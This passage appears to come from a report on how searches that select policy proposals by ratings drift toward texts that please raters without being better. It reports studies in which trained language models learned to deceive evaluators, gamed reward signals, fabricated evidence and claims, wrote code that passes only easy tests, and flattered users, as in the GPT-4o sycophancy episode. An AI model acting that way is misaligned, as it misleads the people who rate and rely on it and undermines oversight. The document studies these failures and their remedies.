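A proposal's children inherit rating errors caused by its content. If all the judges underestimate the cost of maintaining equipment, for example, they will overrate proposals with a lot of it, and selection will favour equipment in every generation, along with real merits. If real merits account for four fifths of the inherited differences in rating and this mistake for one fifth, about a fifth of the improvement in ratings will be false. The false share grows once the search has found most of the real improvements and adding equipment is the easiest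 way left to raise ratings.

A rater model makes this worse if it stays the same throughout, since the search can use the same weakness again and again. Gao and colleagues estimate what would happen if researchers retrained the model k times at equal distances along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. Retraining doesn't change α, so the loss from ordinary noise remains. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it is the closest they come to an evolutionary search with new votes in each generation.

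The general shape of the curves probably carries over to policy proposals, because a search that keeps moving away from familiar proposals should eventually reach some that are scored wrongly. The values of α and β don't carry over, so they can't be used to work out the generation at which a policy search should stop. They differ even between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two.

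### Remedies and what they cost

The best first step is to use a fresh panel for the final ranking. With the 100 proposals that have one rating each, an organizer can send the top ten to ten new raters each and rank them by the new ratings alone. This takes 100 more ratings and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to about 2.3. Using those 100 ratings to rate every proposal a second time would raise it to only 2.05. The new panel's rating of the winner will still be about 0.2 too high, because the winner is again chosen for having the highest of several noisy averages.

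*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise recommends evaluating an optimised system with human judgements not used in its training. The organisers have to keep the final raters out of the earlier rounds, which is hard in a small town or a narrow field of expertise. If they revise the winner after seeing the results, they need a new panel to evaluate it.

Shrinking scores towards the mean costs no extra votes on the proposals. The corrected score is

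mean + reliability × (rating − mean)

Shrinking scores toward the mean corrects the winner's score, but it can change the order only when proposals have different numbers of raters. Suppose the mean is 0 and a single rater's score has a reliability of 0.5. A proposal rated 2.0 by one person shrinks to 1.0, while one rated 1.6 by ten people shrinks only to 1.45 and now ranks higher.

Aouad and colleagues show why shrinking works. If each score is the expected quality given all the comparisons, it remains correct on average for whichever proposal the search picks. But the expectation has to come from the right model of the errors. In the decimal-point example, halving a rating of 1,000 still leaves the proposal far ahead, whereas a correct model would disregard the rating. Shrinking also requires an estimate of reliability, so at least some proposals need several raters. Because it holds back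 new proposals with few votes, it suits the final ranking better than deciding which proposals survive an early generation.

Stopping early limits extremal errors, but if the only error is ordinary noise, stopping at 100 proposals instead of 1,000 lowers the winner's expected quality from 2.29 to 1.77. To decide when to stop, organisers can ask new people to rate the leading proposals every few generations, and stop when these ratings level off while the search's own scores keep rising. Having 20 people rate five leading proposals at five points in the search takes 500 ratings. Small improvements will be hard to detect with so few ratings, so organisers may stop a little too soon or too late.

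Another option is to choose at random from the top-rated proposals. With ordinary noise this lowers the expected quality, from 1.77 for the winner out of 100 proposals to 1.22 for a random member of the top ten. Choosing at random does much better when errors are rare and enormous. In the decimal-point example with 1,000 proposals, a random pick from the top 100 has an expected quality of about 1.74, compared with 1.19 for the winner. With 10,000 proposals, a random pick from the top 1,000 still has an expected quality of 1.74, while the winner's is zero.

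The group has to be large, though. Almost all of the top ten out of 10,000 proposals would have scores with huge errors, so picking among them at random would gain nothing. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues describes this situation, where random choice above a very high threshold also fails. A lottery is also hard to defend to the public. An official could instead choose from the group using a stated criterion that the score doesn't include, such as how soon a town could start.

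Combining criteria helps more when their errors are independent. With 100 proposals, averaging two equally noisy ratings with independent errors raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to only 1.90, and if both ratings always make the same error, it doesn't rise at all. A second rater model trained on the same votes as the first may therefore add little. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several models, or scoring more pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation.

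Using the lower of two independent cost-benefit estimates protects against errors like a misplaced decimal point. Averaging them doesn't, because half of an enormous error is still enormous. If each estimate has a one-in-1,000 chance of a huge error in the proposal's favour, both will have one in only one in a million proposals. This method requires a second team of analysts, and it is biased against proposals that one team understands and the other doesn't.

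## Proposals that win over raters without being better

A fresh panel removes most of the luck from the winner's rating, because the new raters make different mistakes. It doesn't remove the advantage of a proposal that won through its wording, since the new raters read the same words. Each proposal in a search builds on earlier ones, so an appealing phrase passes from parent to child as easily as a good policy measure does.

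Proposals can win over raters without being better even if nobody intends it. If a language model writes several versions of a proposal and people pick their favorite, selection keeps whatever made them like it, whether that was a better policy or warmer wording.

### One policy, five texts

In an invented example, a town considers a proposal. Every version begins, "Cut the speed limit to 30 km/h on twelve streets near schools and install two cameras." In each round, a model writes five versions of the rest of the text, and raters choose their favourite.

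| Round | Rest of the text | What raters liked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "The €300,000 will come from road repairs, so potholes will get worse over the next few years. Injuries should fall, but we don't know by how much." | |
| 1 | "The €300,000 will come from road repairs, so potholes will get worse over the next few years. Injuries will fall." | Confidence |
| 2 | "The €300,000 will come from road repairs. Injuries will fall from the first week." | A benefit now, and no mention of harm later |
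| 3 | "Existing funds will cover the cost. Injuries will fall from the first week." | No visible cost |
| 4 | "Existing funds will cover the cost. Injuries will fall from the first week, and the whole town will become a safer, friendlier place. Parents here have always known their streets better than any planner." | A vague promise and flattery |

The town would get the same policy every time, with the same cameras, bill and potholes. Raters who join in round 3 never see the sentence about potholes, so they can't object that it's missing.

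Suppose the appeal of the five versions has a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and raters reliably pick the most appealing one. The best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the rating rises by about 0.23 points per round and 0.93 points over four rounds. A different policy that really is half a point better, but still has its plain original text, would then be rated lower.

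*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers from language models because the answers were assertive, flattering or long.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the problem worse. RLHF fits a rater model to people's judgements, then trains a language model to produce outputs that the rater model scores highly. In a reading task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

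The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering students, who had ten minutes per program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two rater models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public chatbot website. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

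| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The answers became hardly any more correct. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try but failed harder ones.

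These results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the training code. For example, the software cut off some inputs before they reached the model, including about 35% of the programming prompts. When they reran a corrected version of the reading experiment that used general preferences, with a newer model, training seemed to make the answers much more accurate. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

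A model given only part of the passage often can't find the right answer, but it can still learn to argue better for a wrong one. The faulty experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but it represents fairly well a search that can no longer improve its proposals. For example, if the search has no information that the school by the junction closed last year, it can't fix the proposal for cameras there and can only make it sound better.

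### Competing for simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that won a majority. This resembles one generation of an evolutionary search in which only the winners reproduce.

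In the version that worked better on average, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for misleading content in about 1,000 messages per task:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
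| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, misleading messages became more common, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou mostly quote relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, but GPT-4o still found no disinformation in more than 95% of those posts. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase was about four messages in a thousand.

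One example, a pitch for a watch case, resembles the road-safety text. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After training on winning pitches alone, the model described "high-quality materials". After training on the audience's thoughts as well, it described soft and flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention.

Every training run used a simulated audience. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches with people, and the trained model's text won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated customers. They didn't test the election statements with people. Those statements are the nearest thing in the study to policy proposals, and real voters may know enough to punish a false claim.

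The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, the models' win rates rose by a similar amount or more. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common, but disinformation in the election statements didn't increase on average. So a text can become more popular without becoming less truthful, at least with some audiences.

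In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. One language model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, who stated the probability of convicting after each of three rounds. Because the prosecutor was allowed to use only the listed evidence, Wei and colleagues could identify invented claims fairly reliably.

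The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on changing the juror's mind. With a juror who started at 10%, Qwen3-8B at first raised the probability by an average of 37 percentage points, and by 86 after 100 training steps. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Sceptical jurors made the problem worse. Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a sceptical one. This is a concern for bridging-based ranking, where a proposal has to convince the group that likes it least. If the text is easier to change than the policy, the search may produce misleading text to win that group over.

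But the juror was a model too, and honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind. The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of online training. Training for business success raised the rate by two points, and training for honesty lowered it by two.

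### What moves human readers

The largest source for experiments with people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

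The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims. Asking the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point.

One of their methods resembles selection in a policy search. They fitted a rater model to 56,283 conversations, had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the reply with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were more alike.

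This result matters because a policy search compares proposals with one another. If one model writes them all equally persuasively, much of the effect of its persuasiveness cancels out. The experiment shows that texts by the same model can still differ enough in persuasiveness to affect which ones are selected.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

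However, false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy probably arises because a model that has to supply many facts gets more of them wrong.

The newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares models with skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Professional fundraisers did no better than the debaters.

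People were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. So a panel judging proposals by language models can't be relied on to vote down the false ones.

Both studies measured agreement with one position, not a choice between two proposals. The largest effects also required a conversation of about ten minutes. But in the 2025 study, conversations with two GPT models moved opinions 2.9 and 3.6 points (41% and 52%) more than a single 200-word message did. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points, and such a message is much closer to what a rater of policy proposals reads than a conversation is.

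### When users preferred flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals OpenAI used in training. OpenAI believes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

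Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

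This account shows that real users in a small trial can give good ratings to the very fault that a search has introduced, because they like being flattered. It comes from the company responsible, which calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. An institution could similarly let its experts block misleading texts even when raters like them. In the search by Barnett and colleagues, experts could veto only measures that were legally or technically impossible.

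### People who rig the ranking

Some people will try to distort the ranking. Suppose 50 people cast 1,000 votes on random pairs from 200 proposals, so each proposal is in about 10 pairs, and a mediocre one wins 5 of them. Then 20 supporters of that proposal cast 50 votes each. Together they see it about 10 times and choose it every time, which raises its record to 15 wins out of 20, a gain of about 190 Elo points. If each person counts once however often they vote, the proposal's support rises only to 64%, a gain of about 100 points.

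Vote counts are unreliable if one person can pretend to be many. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the commission received were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million for repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against it under invented names. A search that lets people vote without checking their identity is open to the same fraud. An invited panel chosen by lot is much harder to fill with a proposal's supporters.

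Near-duplicate entries can distort a ranking even if every vote is honest. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by pairwise votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private model versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is. The entrant also learns from the tests which style voters prefer. A policy search can merge near-copies before voting and limit how many versions each organisation may enter.

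Voters can also misreport their preferences. Say your favourite is A, its main rival B has a rating of 1600, and the program asks you to compare B with a poor proposal C, rated 1400. With K = 32, an honest vote for B raises its rating by about 8 points, while a dishonest vote for C lowers it by about 24. The lie leaves B about 32 points lower than an honest vote would have, and C gains about 24 points, so it may now survive. The organisers can't tell a single dishonest vote from an honest difference of opinion. They can only look for voters who repeatedly reject strong proposals in favour of weak ones, and some of those voters will just have unusual tastes.

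### Shorter texts and fixed headings

Limiting a text's length reduces its power to persuade but leaves most of it. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about as much and as slowly as the debaters. The average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models' effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to 10, which only brought them level with debaters who had received extra coaching. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show what a word limit would do alone.

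Fixed headings could reduce omissions. If every proposal has to state who pays, what gets worse and when, the road-safety proposal can't leave out the potholes. However, none of these experiments tested headings, and a proposal could still list something trivial under "What gets worse".

A more thorough remedy would be to discard the old wording before the final vote and have someone who hasn't seen the winning texts write new descriptions of all the finalists, using each proposal's list of measures and costs. Appealing phrases in the old texts then couldn't affect the final ranking. The writer could still favour one proposal, but that bias wouldn't come from 15 generations of selection.

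### Critics and fact-checkers

A critic can show raters what a proposal leaves out. The best-known evidence comes from Khan and colleagues (2024), whose data Wen and colleagues used to fit one of their rater models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a passage, and people who couldn't see the passage chose between them. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. But each question had a correct answer, and the debaters could quote the passage as evidence. Critics of a policy often have no such text to quote, because its effects, such as the number of injuries that cameras will prevent, aren't known yet.

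The model that wrote a proposal is a poor choice of critic. Wei and colleagues asked models trained as prosecutors whether claims the models had invented were true. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them. They did even worse when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor.

When a critic finds false or misleading claims in a policy proposal, the search should lower the proposal's fitness, because detecting them isn't enough. Wei and colleagues found that training the models to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make their persuasion more honest. The best compromise between honesty and persuasion came from combining instructions on acceptable techniques, a few honest examples, and a score penalty for misleading techniques.

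Fact-checking is becoming cheap enough to use in every generation of the search. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Fabricating facts didn't make the models more persuasive, so removing false claims should lose a proposal few votes. But the text can still be one-sided afterwards. Fact-checking would leave in "Existing funds will cover the cost", which is true, and "a safer, friendlier place", which is too vague to refute.

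Experts can be misled as well. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced, and their pay depended on being right, but they had only minutes per answer. A search that selected critics by how many votes they changed would soon favor critics who were persuasive without being right. It is safer to judge experts on whether their specific objections turn out to be correct, and to publish those objections so that other experts can dispute them.

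### Deliberation and delay

Learning about an issue before voting should protect people somewhat, but the evidence for this is thin. In the 2026 study, the models' advantage over human persuaders was less than a quarter smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points).

Deliberation can even create another way to persuade raters. Citizens who question a language model about the proposals are having the kind of conversation that moved opinions more than a written message did. Even without a model, a group can talk itself into a mistake if its most confident members are wrong. Organisers can reduce the risk by giving the group critics from several sides and collecting private votes before and after the discussion. If the votes shift a lot, someone should find out which argument caused the shift and check that argument, though a large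 shift isn't proof of manipulation.

A second vote some months after the first would remove much of the temporary enthusiasm for a proposal. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Waiting would also remove some enthusiasm that the proposal deserved, because people forget good arguments too. With a six-month wait in every generation, 15 generations would take more than seven years, so the delay makes sense only for the finalists.

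Raters learn more about a policy if they live with it before rating it, as the voters in Koster and colleagues' game did, or at least see its results, as the later reviewers in Si and colleagues' study did. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. When a real trial would take too long, *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which raters give feedback after seeing a simulation of what happens next. The simulation would need to be trustworthy, and for policy it would rely on the outcome predictor, which makes errors.

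A trial has to last long enough for the harms to appear. After six months with the new cameras, parents on the twelve streets would have seen cars slow down, but most of the potholes would not have formed yet.
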